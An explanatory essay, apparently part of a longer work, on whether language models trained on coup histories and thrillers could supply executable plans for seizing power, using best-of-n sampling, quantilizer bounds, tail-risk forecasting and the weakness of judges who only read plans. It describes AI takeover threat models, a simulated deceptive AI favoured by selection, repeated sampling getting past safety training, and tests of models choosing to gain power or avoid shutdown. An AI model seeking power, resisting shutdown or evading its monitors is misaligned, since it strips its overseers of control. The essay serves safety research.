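# Whether human-written text contains workable plans for seizing power

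## The concern about rare text, the reply, and the terms

A large language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Companies build these models from enormous collections of human writing, which include histories of coups, political thrillers and guides to manipulating people. An AI system that draws its ideas from such a model might therefore come across a plan for a power grab, meaning an attempt to take control of a state or another institution against its rules. People disagree about whether any such plan would work.

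The question matters most for systems with limited computing power. A system with unlimited computing power could examine every possible plan, so what people had written would hardly matter. A limited system needs a source of candidate plans, and a model of human text is an obvious one.

### How a language model produces a plan

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, describe a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. In their example the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write, the program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes fresh probabilities for the word after that. (The units are really tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The probability of a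 whole text $w_1 \ldots w_m$ in answer to a request $r$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$P(w_1 \ldots w_m \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(w_i \mid r, w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

For any request, a model has a plan distribution, meaning the probabilities with which it proposes different plans. The probability of any particular page of text is tiny because it is the product of hundreds of probabilities below one, so it makes more sense to ask about kinds of plan. The probability that a model proposes a coup is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that propose one.

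Developers set these probabilities by pretraining, in which they train the network to predict each next token across a vast amount of text. The result is a base model, which has had no training to act as an assistant. Developers then turn it into a chatbot by instruction tuning, which continues the training on examples of instructions paired with good responses. A base model proposes a given plan about as often as people would write it, so its distribution over plans is a human-like prior (in statistics, a "prior" is the set of probabilities one starts with). Later training moves the distribution away from this prior, often on purpose.

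### Proposing and picking

If a model has ten thousand candidates for each token, there are 10^400 possible plans of a hundred tokens, or about a paragraph. No computer can score them all. A limited agent can instead use best-of-*n*, which means drawing *n* plans from a model, having a judge score them, and keeping the one with the highest score. The judge may be a person, another model, or a real-world test.

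The method works well in programming. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) tested language models on a set of programming problems. The best score with a single attempt per problem was 41.4%. With 200 ordinary attempts per problem, at least one attempt succeeded on 60.6%. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet first wrote varied plans in plain language and then turned them into code, it solved 77.0% with 200 attempts. The diversity of the ideas predicted the gain. These models are old by now, but the pattern is still relevant. The judge is relevant too, and programming has about as good a judge as any field, because running the code shows whether it passes the tests.

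*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum essay, applies the same procedure to plans for acting in the world. It considers a model trained on human writing and prompted to answer as a good person would. A single plan drawn from the model is roughly what a random good person would do, which is very unlikely to be a takeover of the world and equally unlikely to be a breakthrough in quantum chemistry. Drawing many plans and keeping the best gives results that are more powerful but less typical of what people do. The model might imitate a more capable biologist than any now alive or, in the essay's worst case, a deceptive AI pretending to be one. A commenter replied that this trade-off between power and safety probably matters less than whether the training text was safe. Coup histories and thrillers are examples of unsafe training text.

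### Random plans and human plans

A well-known argument about dangerous plans starts from a different distribution. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, imagines drawing a random plan from "the space of all writable plans", "weighted by length" (commenters took this to mean that shorter plans count for more). In his scenario, all we know about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain on a computer. He claims that carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everybody.

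He gives two reasons, neither of which involves malice or self-awareness. Achieving a goal that hard requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. Also, whatever the goal, plans succeed more often when they include steps to gather resources and remove threats, and humans use resources and could build a rival AI.

The claim drew objections in the LessWrong comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. One commenter did not see why most plans would be lethal if the only condition is that they succeed. Bensinger copied in Quintin Pope's reply to a draft of the post on Twitter. Pope thought the premise worked against the conclusion because human plans don't look like random draws, human brains also came out of a search process, and present AI systems learn mostly by predicting human text. Another commenter suggested that Bensinger drop the word "random" and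 argue that artificial networks lack the biology and culture that shape human plans, so their plans will differ from ours more than ours differ from each other.

Bensinger had partly anticipated this. He wrote that training a system on human text does not produce "humans plus noise". In his view, a system that imitates people well enough to do superhuman engineering is more likely to be an alien optimiser that happens to be good at imitation. If he is right, the human-like prior is a fair description only of models that have not gone far beyond the text they learned from.

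Bensinger limits his thought experiment to plans that would work, but a plan drawn from those people write might not. Most would be dull (ask a friend, apply for a grant, hire somebody), and one that did involve seizing power might be a scene from a novel.

### The concern

No single author appears to have set out both the concern about rare text and the reply to it. The version here combines claims from several sources, most of them written to argue about something else.

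1. People have written many plans for seizing power, real and invented, and developers train models on this writing.
2. A model trained on it gives such plans some probability, even in answer to requests that hardly call for them.
3. An agent that draws many plans and keeps the best will reach plans that it would almost never propose in a single draw.
4. Control over people and resources helps with most goals, so a judge that looks only at results will tend to rank a power grab highly.
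5. The agent therefore ends up with a plan for seizing power, which it can act on if the plan is sound.

The better argument for the claim about probability is based on the training text. A language model that has learned from thousands of accounts of coups will give coups a high enough probability to turn up in sampling. A weaker argument relies on the softmax, the function in the model's last stage that turns the network's raw scores into probabilities. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) explains that the softmax necessarily gives some probability even to unrealistic continuations. Every plan that anyone could write therefore has a probability above zero. This proves too little, because the same is true of every string of gibberish, and a plan with a probability of 10^-300 will never turn up.

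Having a plan also doesn't mean an AI system will act on it. Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sorts the conditions for a rational takeover attempt into three groups. The system must be an agent that can make plans, act on them and stick to them. It must care about outcomes in the world, over a long enough period for a takeover to help bring them about. And its incentives must favour the attempt, which depends on how good its best harmless option is, how much it would value having taken over, how much it dislikes the steps involved, how likely it is to succeed, and how much it minds failing.

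Carlsmith lists "takeover-inclusive search" among the agent's necessary features, meaning that the system has to consider a takeover plan at all. If someone asks you for coffee, you don't consider conquering the world to make sure you can get it. Sampling many plans weakens this protection, since an agent that drafts a million ways to fetch coffee may well include that one. Carlsmith adds that you would reject the plan at once if you did think of it, and a judge that weighed the downsides and the chance of failure would do the same. The concern therefore applies only if the judge ignores some of these factors or the plan has a good chance of success.

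On Carlsmith's reading, the classic arguments about AI takeover assume a system so powerful that it could easily take over by many different routes. Without that assumption, it is much less clear whether an attempt is worth making. A system that depends on plans people have already written is far from having many easy routes.

### The reply

According to the reply, a model can propose power grabs, but the proposals wouldn't be much use. Historians explain why a coup happened and what followed, but they seldom record who called which barracks, what he promised, and why he was believed. Thriller plots have to convince readers, but they don't have to work in practice. The more power a plan is supposed to deliver, the more likely it is to come from fiction, so an agent that selects strongly for impressive plans will tend to pick fictional ones.

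The reply rests on a distinction between a described plan, which says what was or would be done but lacks the detail needed to do it, and an executable plan, which somebody could carry out. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) drew much the same distinction for AI systems. He argued that planning requires both knowledge of the available actions, with their preconditions and effects, and the ability to assemble that knowledge into a sequence whose steps don't interfere with each other. He thought that many papers crediting models with planning had mistaken general planning knowledge for executable plans. The mistake is easy to make when nobody means to carry the plan out directly, as in his example of a "wedding plan". People who bought travel guidebooks that others had generated with language models discovered this distinction when they tried to use them.

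Part of his case is now out of date. Valmeekam, Marquez, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans would run without errors and reach their goals. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (since revised), tested newer models on 360 new, much harder tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planning program solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, a change that had sharply reduced GPT-4's performance.

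So the reply can no longer rest on the claim that models can't put a plan together. It can still rest on the fact that each of those 360 tasks came with a complete formal list of the possible actions, what each one requires and what it changes, while no history of a coup comes with such a list. This argument is slightly awkward, because Kambhampati thought supplying planning knowledge was what language models were good at. The dispute is now over whether the text contains the necessary knowledge, and whether a capable model could fill the gaps.

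### Two meanings of "tail"

"Tail" can mean two things here, and confusing them makes the arguments on both sides look stronger than they are. The low-probability tail contains the outputs a model rarely produces, whatever their quality. The high-score tail contains the outputs that rank highest on some measure, such as the power a plan is claimed to bring or would actually bring.

Most of the low-probability tail is junk. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2019) found that sampling directly from a model's probabilities gave incoherent text, and attributed this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that are individually improbable but have a significant combined probability. If they make up 1% of the probability at every step, a text of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one, and one bad token can make everything after it incoherent.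 A lecture in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* gives a made-up example in which pure sampling continues a sentence about Paris with "accordion Tuesday gravel". To fix this, Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which draws each token only from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%.

This doesn't remove the concern. A plan for a coup consists of ordinary words, and the only improbable part may be the few tokens where the text turns towards a coup. Nucleus sampling blocks the plan only if it excludes one of those tokens. The junk wastes many draws but otherwise matters little to an agent with a competent judge, since the judge discards it.

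Which plans score highest depends on the judge. A judge that reads plans and rewards the power they promise will favour plans from novels. Trying the plans out would leave only those that work, but nobody can carry out two hundred coups as a test, the way a programmer can run two hundred pieces of code.

### When a plan is executable

Corrêa and colleagues use "plan" in the formal sense of a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. The starting state includes the person who is acting. Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, pointed out that an agent considering a plan has to ask whether its physical prerequisites hold and whether he has all the information he needs to carry it out. A plan is therefore executable only if a stated actor, with stated resources, could carry it out at a given place and time with a real chance of success.

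A note that reads "Catch the 7:40 ferry, get the key from the neighbour, turn off the water" is a complete plan for the owner's sister. She lives near the harbour, the neighbour knows her, and she remembers that the stopcock is behind the washing machine. A stranger who finds the note can catch the ferry, but the neighbour won't give him the key. In winter, when there is no early ferry, the same words are no use to the sister either.

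Political scientists define a coup partly by who carries it out. Powell and Thyne, who maintain a widely used list of coups since 1950, count a coup attempt when soldiers, or other "elites within the state apparatus", try openly and illegally to remove the country's leader. The attempt succeeds if the perpetrators, or their agents, hold power for at least seven days. An executable plan for a coup therefore has to cover the week after the takeover as well as the takeover itself, and it needs an insider to carry it out. Someone with no post and no subordinates who follows the same steps is not attempting a coup under this definition, though he may be attempting another kind of power grab. The same is true of an AI system, unless it acts through an insider it has persuaded or one who is using it.

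## How far picking the best of many samples reaches

An agent that relies on best-of-*n* succeeds only if the model produces an executable plan in at least one of the *n* samples and the judge picks that plan over the others. The chance that at least one sample contains such a plan can mostly be calculated from *n* and the chance that any single sample does.

### How many draws a rare plan takes

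Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of producing an executable plan in a single draw. The draw fails with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent draws all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one hit}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Setting this probability to one half and solving for $n$ gives $n = \ln 2 / (-\ln(1-p))$, or about $0.69/p$ when $p$ is small. An even chance of drawing at least one one-in-a-thousand plan takes about 690 samples, and for a one-in-a-million plan it takes about 690,000.

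After $1/p$ draws the average number of hits is one, but the chance of at least one hit is only 63%, because some runs get two or three hits and others get none. These two quantities are easy to confuse. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. It correctly says that this makes one harmful answer a day on average, but the formula it prints beside that claim is the one above, which gives the chance of at least one harmful answer, 0.63.

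Suppose a plan involves 20 decisions, such as whom to approach first, what to offer him and when to move, and all 20 have to be right. The numbers in this example are invented, and it assumes for now that each decision is right or wrong independently of the others. If the model gets each decision right with probability 0.8, the whole plan is right with probability $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%, and 60 draws give an even chance of at least one correct plan. If the probability for each decision is 0.3, the probability for the whole plan is $3.5 \times 10^{-11}$, and an even chance takes about 20 billion draws.

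| Chance that each decision is right | Chance that all 20 are right | Whole plans drawn for an even chance | Average draws if each step can be tested first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 60 | 25 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in a million | 727,000 | 40 |
| 0.3 | about 1 in 29 billion | 20 billion | 67 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10^20 | 7 × 10^19 | 200 |

Twenty billion draws is conceivable, since people send language models billions of queries every day. It would equal a few days of everyone's use, all devoted to one plan. An agent with limited computing power couldn't generate that many plans, and it would also have to judge them.

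The assumption that decisions are independent matters a lot. Suppose the model has the right picture of the situation in one draw out of ten and then gets each decision right with probability 0.8. In the other nine it has the wrong picture and gets each decision right with probability 0.3. On average it gets 35% of its decisions right, and if those were independent, an even chance of drawing a fully correct plan would take about 900 million draws. But when the picture is right, the decisions tend to be right together, so an even chance takes only about 600 draws. A low average score on single decisions therefore doesn't prove that a whole plan is out of reach. Drawing more plans doesn't help, though, if the model has the wrong picture in every draw because the fact it needs is in no text.

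An executable coup plan could also be rare in the model's output for either of two reasons. First, the model seldom writes about coups when asked about something else, which is easy to overcome by asking for a coup plan. Second, few of the coup plans it writes would work. Asking for "a plan that works" helps with this only as far as the model can distinguish working plans from the rest.

### Testing one step at a time

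The last column of the table describes an agent that can check each step before going on to the next. With a 0.3 chance of success per attempt, it needs on average $1/0.3$, or 3.3, attempts for each step, so a twenty-step plan takes about 67 attempts. An agent that has to write the whole plan without checking any step needs 20 billion draws of the full plan.

This is because the blind agent's chances of success at each step multiply, while the agent with feedback adds up its attempts at each step. Halving the chance per step doubles the work for an agent with feedback but multiplies it by $2^{20}$, about a million, for the blind agent. No realistic increase in sample count makes up for this, so what an agent can test matters more than how many samples it can draw. This is part of why sampling works so well in programming, where a failed test uses almost no resources and leaves the program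 intact.

Mistakes are more dangerous in a power grab, because testing a step often means taking it. A plotter finds out whether a colonel is willing by sounding him out, and an unwilling colonel may report the conversation. Suppose each wrong attempt has a 5% chance of exposing the plot. Each attempt then has a 0.3 chance of being right and a $0.7 \times 0.05 = 0.035$ chance of exposing the plot and ending it, and otherwise the agent tries again. The chance of getting a step right before exposure is $0.3/0.335$, or about 0.90, and the chance of getting through all 20 steps is about 11%. If the risk of exposure were 1% per wrong attempt, the chance of getting through all 20 would be about 63%. An agent that acts in the world and sees what happens can get this sort of feedback, but how useful it is depends on how many mistakes the agent can survive.

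### Quantilizers

Selection also moves the result away from what people normally do, but there is a way to limit how far. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes briefly. A quantilizer starts from a distribution over actions that its designers trust, for example actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, then picks at random from the top fraction $q$, such as the top 10%.

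The limit follows in two steps. Write $D(a)$ for the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution and $Q(a)$ for its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer throws away everything below the cut-off and scales up what remains so that the probabilities again add to one. Since what remains has a total probability of $q$, scaling multiplies each action by $1/q$, and no action ever becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before:

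$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

(The action that sits right on the cut-off gets whatever is left over, which is no more than this.) Now give each action a harm $c(a)$ that is zero or positive and that may be entirely missing from the goal. Then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

Picking at random from the top 10% of a trusted distribution causes at most ten times the expected harm of sampling from the whole distribution, and picking from the top 1% causes at most a hundred times. This bound is useful because it holds even if nobody knows what the harm consists of. If one in ten million of the base model's answers is a harmful power grab, then at most one in 100,000 answers will be from a quantilizer that samples from the top 1%. The rate is that high only if every such plan ranks in the top 1%, though a judge that rewards power might well put them there.

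Nearly the same rule applies to best-of-*n*. It can return a power grab only if at least one of the $n$ draws was one, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times the chance in a single draw. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a forum introduction to the idea, calls taking the best of *n* samples "almost as good" as quantilizing and simpler to build.

Another commenter there asked why the agent should pick at random rather than always take the action at the 95th percentile. An agent that always takes the same action gives it a probability of one, however unlikely a person was to take it, so the ratio $Q(a)/D(a)$ has no useful limit. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that, if all you know is that the trusted distribution does limited harm on average, no strategy gives a better guaranteed result than a quantilizer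 for the same departure from that distribution.

He also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks (a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game), giving the agents a score that differed from what the designer wanted. Agents trained to maximise the score gamed it every time. In pinball, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers on all three tasks. On the hopping robot task, the strictest quantilizer, which kept the top 1%, also clearly beat an agent that simply imitated human players. On the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee.

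The guarantee is weaker when the harm is a seizure of power, partly because it depends on how likely such a seizure is under the trusted distribution. MIRI hoped that a quantilizer would seldom seize control of resources if the distribution gave that a very low probability. A model trained on human text doesn't give it a very low probability. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* made this point about language models, whose predictions of human behavior are skewed by the fiction in their training data. One reply to *Quantilizers and Generative Models* also objected that the guarantee disappears if the hidden harm has no upper limit. The derivation needs only a finite average harm under the trusted distribution. But if one action in ten million could be a permanent takeover of the world, that average may already be unacceptable, and the guarantee would allow a hundred times as much.

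Repetition is probably the most serious problem. MIRI says that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that picks from the top 10% at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence of steps up to $10^{20}$ times as likely. The step-by-step search in the table needed 67 draws to find a plan with a probability of one in 29 billion. No single choice in that search looks extreme, since the model would have proposed each correct step 30% of the time. An agent limited to a few dozen draws per decision can therefore still end up with a plan that a person would almost never have written.

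### Whose plan a rare sample is

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn worried less about the arithmetic than about where rare samples come from. A language model writes by imitating some kind of writer, and many kinds can fit the same request. Asking for the plan of "a good and extremely capable person" already raises the chance of a bad outcome a little, because capable people can do more damage by mistake. His example is a biologist whose very useful invention happens to make engineered pandemics more likely. Picking the best of many samples adds his worst case, a simulated deceptive AI, which is more likely to turn up the more samples the agent draws.

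A calculation with made-up numbers supports him. Suppose that one answer in 100,000 comes from a simulated AI posing as a biologist, and that half of these answers are brilliant. Of the answers that imitate real biologists, only one in a million is brilliant. Then a brilliant answer is five times as likely to come from the simulated AI as from a simulated person, although nearly all the answers come from simulated people. A judge that selects for brilliance would therefore favor the AI's answers, even if it isn't looking for an AI.

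The calculation assumes that the simulated AI really is brilliant half the time. A model that learned about scheming AIs from text learned mostly from fiction, and a character described as brilliant knows only what the novelist managed to write down. If the model knows only what its text contains, the greater danger is that the judge mistakes an impressive manner for brilliance. But if the model has abilities that no single writer had, a simulated AI character might use all of them.

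Jermyn also objects to the amount of computation required. Drawing $n$ samples and keeping the best gives about $\log_2 n$ bits of selection, where one bit means choosing the better half. A thousand samples give about 10 bits and a million give about 20, so each further bit doubles the number of samples needed. He thought that a developer with that much computing power would do better to train a bigger model, and concluded that quantilizing adds little to what the underlying model can already do safely.

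The replies were fairly sympathetic. One commenter said that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a model of human behaviour, not to make generative models safer, and only where the agent doesn't need to filter very hard. To avoid filtering every time, the same person suggested training a second model on the filtered outputs so that it produces good ones directly. Another proposed asking for the work of a pretty good biologist and feeding the outputs back into training, so that the model's idea of "pretty good" drifts upwards. Jermyn allowed that a gradual climb might avoid a sudden switch to imitating a deceptive AI, but he didn't find this very comforting, because there could be a continuous path from the median human to a dangerous system.

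Training on the selected outputs also lets the gains from sampling accumulate. If a developer keeps the best of every thousand samples and trains on those, the new model starts at the level the old one reached only with its best sample in a thousand, and the next round of selection improves on that. Whether the plans get better or only score higher depends on how well the judge recognizes good plans.

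### Forecasting rare outputs

All of this depends on $p$, which in practice nobody knows. A thousand samples from a model are too few to estimate the probability of an output that appears once in a million. Two groups have found ways to estimate such probabilities without drawing millions of samples.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured, for each request, the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. Most requests give very low probabilities, and the few with much higher ones account for most of the risk. The researchers took the ten highest probabilities in a test set and transformed them with a double logarithm. Under extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics about record highs and lows, the transformed values should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests.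 Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

Researchers used 100 to 1,000 test requests to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. In the misuse tests, which concerned dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across the sizes they tried, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the data. Underestimates are dangerous because they give developers false confidence.

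One of their tests was about power-seeking. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot, for assistants in areas such as sales and medicine. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one of the two options increased its own power, kept it from being shut down, or copied its data elsewhere. The average error in predicting the highest probability of the misaligned choice was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. When no test prompt had yet pushed the model over 50%, which is when a developer would want a forecast, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18, respectively. The questions were synthetic, as the researchers point out, and a model that picks the power-seeking option in a multiple-choice question may behave differently in an open-ended task.

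Angell and colleagues studied instead how harmfulness varies between answers to the same request. They took 313 harmful requests from a standard test set and, without trying to trick the models, sent each request 10,000 times to each of five openly available, safety-trained models. A second model scored the answers for harm. When each model always chose its most probable next token, Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to 0.3% of the requests and Llama-3.1-8B to 1.6%. After 10,000 samples, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 17.9% for Olmo and 74.0% for Llama. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, the share rose from 16.6% to 99.5%.

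To avoid drawing 10,000 samples each time, they made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations towards compliance. They sampled from that version, which often gives harmful answers, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. This matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. They also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so "asking for a coup plan" has no single value of $p$.

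These experiments are good evidence that repeated sampling gets past a model's reluctance, but much weaker evidence that it can produce executable plans. The models already had the information, and safety training had only made them unlikely to give it. In both studies, a program could also recognise a hit from the text of the answer. Jones and colleagues mostly checked for one particular sentence or a keyword, and Angell and colleagues relied on the scoring model. Neither group tested whether anyone could act on the answers, for obvious reasons.

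### Stumbling into a catastrophe

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of making AI safe, wants to estimate probabilities far too small for any of these methods. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest building something like a doomsday device. Suppose a suggestion is catastrophic only if 20 independent features of it are all extreme, and each is extreme one time in a hundred. The chance of a catastrophic suggestion is then $10^{-40}$, and an agent would need about $7 \times 10^{39}$ draws for an even chance of seeing one.

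The researchers conclude from this reasoning that catastrophic actions are so complex that AI systems "cannot randomly stumble" into them. A system that behaves catastrophically at any noticeable rate must sometimes decide to do so. The researchers find this encouraging because a test then doesn't have to measure the tiny probability of an accident. It only has to detect whether the system would act deliberately under some conditions.

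The argument is convincing for a harmless system and a single answer, and even selecting the best of a billion answers only raises the probability from $10^{-40}$ to about $10^{-31}$. But it assumes the 20 features are independent, and the researchers warn about this assumption. In one of their examples, a network calculates the same complicated yes-or-no value twice and checks whether the two results agree. They always do, but an estimation method that doesn't account for the connection treats them as two independent coin flips and puts the chance of agreement at 50%.

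Human text is full of such connections. Somebody who planned a coup chose the officers, the hour and the radio station to fit together, and a historian who describes the coup writes them down together. A model that has learned the account can reproduce the whole combination at once instead of finding it by chance. The $10^{-40}$ therefore doesn't apply to plans that people have written, and the probability of getting one is closer to how often people wrote such things. It does apply to the part of the plan that no text supplies, such as which officers would go along with it this year.

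### A judge who can only read

Suppose workable plans do turn up, at a rate of one in a million. The judge reads each plan but can't try it out. It is quite a good judge, passing 90% of the workable plans and only 1% of the unworkable ones. Out of a million plans, it passes on average 0.9 workable plans and 10,000 unworkable ones, so about one in 11,000 of the plans it passes works.

In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of plans work, and the judge passes a share $s$ of those and a share $f$ of the rest, the fraction of passed plans that work is

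$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Passing the judge multiplies the odds that a plan works by $s/f$, which here is 90. That raises odds of one in a million to only about 90 in a million. For an even chance that a passed plan works, the ratio would have to be about a million, so the judge could pass no more than about one in a million unworkable plans. Drawing more plans doesn't change the fraction of passed plans that work, because it produces both more workable plans and more unworkable ones that look just as good.

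Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. Three independent judges of this quality would multiply the odds that a plan works by $90^3$, or 729,000, and 42% of the plans that got past all three would work. But judges who read the same page probably won't be independent, because none of them can see a fault that isn't visible on the page.

The Alignment Research Center finds the same difficulty when it imagines a weaker but trusted AI system checking a stronger one's suggestions for catastrophic consequences. The checker can take longer than the stronger system did, question it about each part of a suggestion, and run its own experiments. The researchers still expect two kinds of failure. The stronger system might find a catastrophic action that the checker can't recognise, and the harmless actions that the checker wrongly flags might outnumber the catastrophic ones. The second failure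 is the same base-rate problem. Of the checker's advantages, experiments help most with it because they provide information that isn't in the text of the plan.

Researchers can measure how well judges rate plans they have only read, at least when the plans are harmless. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) did this for research ideas. It used ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some from human experts and some from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that reviewers in an earlier study had scored from written proposals. The study randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. New reviewers scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from.

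Before the ideas were executed, reviewers gave the AI's ideas 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. After execution, the AI's ideas scored 4.1 and the human ideas still scored 4.8. The AI's ideas also lost 1.8 points for excitement and 2.0 overall, while the human ideas lost nothing for excitement and 0.6 overall. The difference in these drops was statistically significant, but the AI's final scores were not significantly lower than the human ones when the researchers counted each idea once.

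The human ideas went through the same two stages and mostly kept their scores, so the drop in the AI's scores can't be mainly due to a stricter second group of reviewers or a general tendency to mark finished papers harder than proposals. Something about the AI's proposals appealed to readers but didn't hold up in the experiments.

The more important result for best-of-*n* is in an appendix, which compares the ideas' scores before and after execution. If reviewers could tell from a proposal how an idea would turn out, the two scores should be positively correlated. For the 24 AI ideas, the correlation was 0.17 for effectiveness, −0.09 overall and −0.32 for excitement, so the ideas that had most excited reviewers did, if anything, worse. For the human ideas, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.21. With so few ideas, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero.

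Suppose an agent has a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.17 with the real quality of the plans, and that both follow a normal distribution. The expected maximum of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24, so the plan the judge scores highest out of 1,000 is on average $0.17 \times 3.24$, or about 0.55, standard deviations better than a random one. A perfect judge would get 0.56 from only two samples. This estimate is rough and may understate the reviewers' accuracy, because the scores after execution also contain a good deal of noise, which makes the measured correlation smaller than the true one.

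The comparison with power grabs is loose in other ways too. It is hard to guess whether a prompting trick will beat existing ones by a few points, and a reader might spot a hopeless coup plan more easily than a mediocre research idea. On the other hand, the reviewers were experts in a field that publishes its results, and the ideas were supposed to be feasible within three months. Few judges of coup plans would have either advantage. The AI system was a 2024 model, and newer ones may write better proposals. That would raise the share of good ideas, but it wouldn't help a reader identify them.

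Before an idea was executed, reviewers often assumed that its method would work and scored it on that basis. One wrote that the paper would be worthy of any conference, but only if the experiments succeeded. After execution, nearly all of them discussed the actual performance, and many noticed weak comparisons, unsuitable measures and high running costs that hardly anyone had mentioned before.

Some faults emerged only when researchers tried to carry out the proposals. One AI idea called for experiments on a dataset of moral dilemmas that doesn't exist, so the researcher had to drop that dataset. Another relied on two real datasets that lacked the information the experiment needed. Six of the AI's ideas, and none of the human ones, proposed recruiting people such as experts or native speakers to check the results. The researchers used automatic checks instead to save time and money, and leaving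 those six ideas out didn't change the conclusions. One researcher found an idea so vague that they had to invent the method. Si and colleagues ended that project and excluded it, so their scores cover only ideas specific enough for someone to carry out.

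## What coup histories, planning files and handbooks contain

However many plans an agent samples from a model, the model can offer a workable one only if it learned that plan from its training text or can build one from pieces of that text. Leaving aside thrillers and manipulation guides, writing about seizing power comes in four main kinds. Event records list coups with their dates and outcomes. Narrative histories describe how particular coups went. Handbooks give general advice to people who want to carry out a coup. Planning files are documents that real plotters wrote for their own use and that were later leaked or declassified.

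The table ranks them by how close they come to an executable plan, with the furthest away at the top.

| Kind of text | Aims | Actors | Sequence | Contingencies | Timings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event record | Removing the leader, by definition | A category, such as "military" | None | None | A date |
| Narrative history | Motives, as historians reconstruct them | Names | Main steps, in outline | Only problems that actually arose | Days, sometimes hours |
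| Handbook | Taking over some state or other | Types of officer and official | General stages | General warnings | Relative only |
| Planning file | A stated goal in one country | Names, though public copies often hide them | Intended steps | Some fallback decisions | Tied to one moment |

The ranking is rough. A handbook covers more stages than most histories do, but it has no particular country in view.

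### Event records

The largest list of coups is the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois. Its current version contains 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies that never reached an attempt. Each event has 29 variables, including the outcome, the type of people who started it, what happened to the leader, and whether a foreign government took part, but not which one. A separate 365-page document gives at least two sources for each event. An early version also had a spreadsheet of event summaries, but the Cline Center withdrew it because the summaries lacked proper citations.

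Other lists give even less detail. Powell and Thyne's dataset codes a successful coup as 2 and a failed one as 1. They added a tentative entry for Niger on 29 August 2026, the day of the event. According to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), soldiers fought forces loyal to the ruling general for several hours across the capital in an apparent attempt to seize power. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) called the same events a mutiny and cited state media reports of hundreds of disaffected soldiers. The difference matters for a list of coups because mutineers don't necessarily want to replace the leader. Powell and Thyne's own example of a mutiny is a police revolt in Nepal over bad food. So even the aim of an event, the most basic part of any plan, can be uncertain when the event is recorded.

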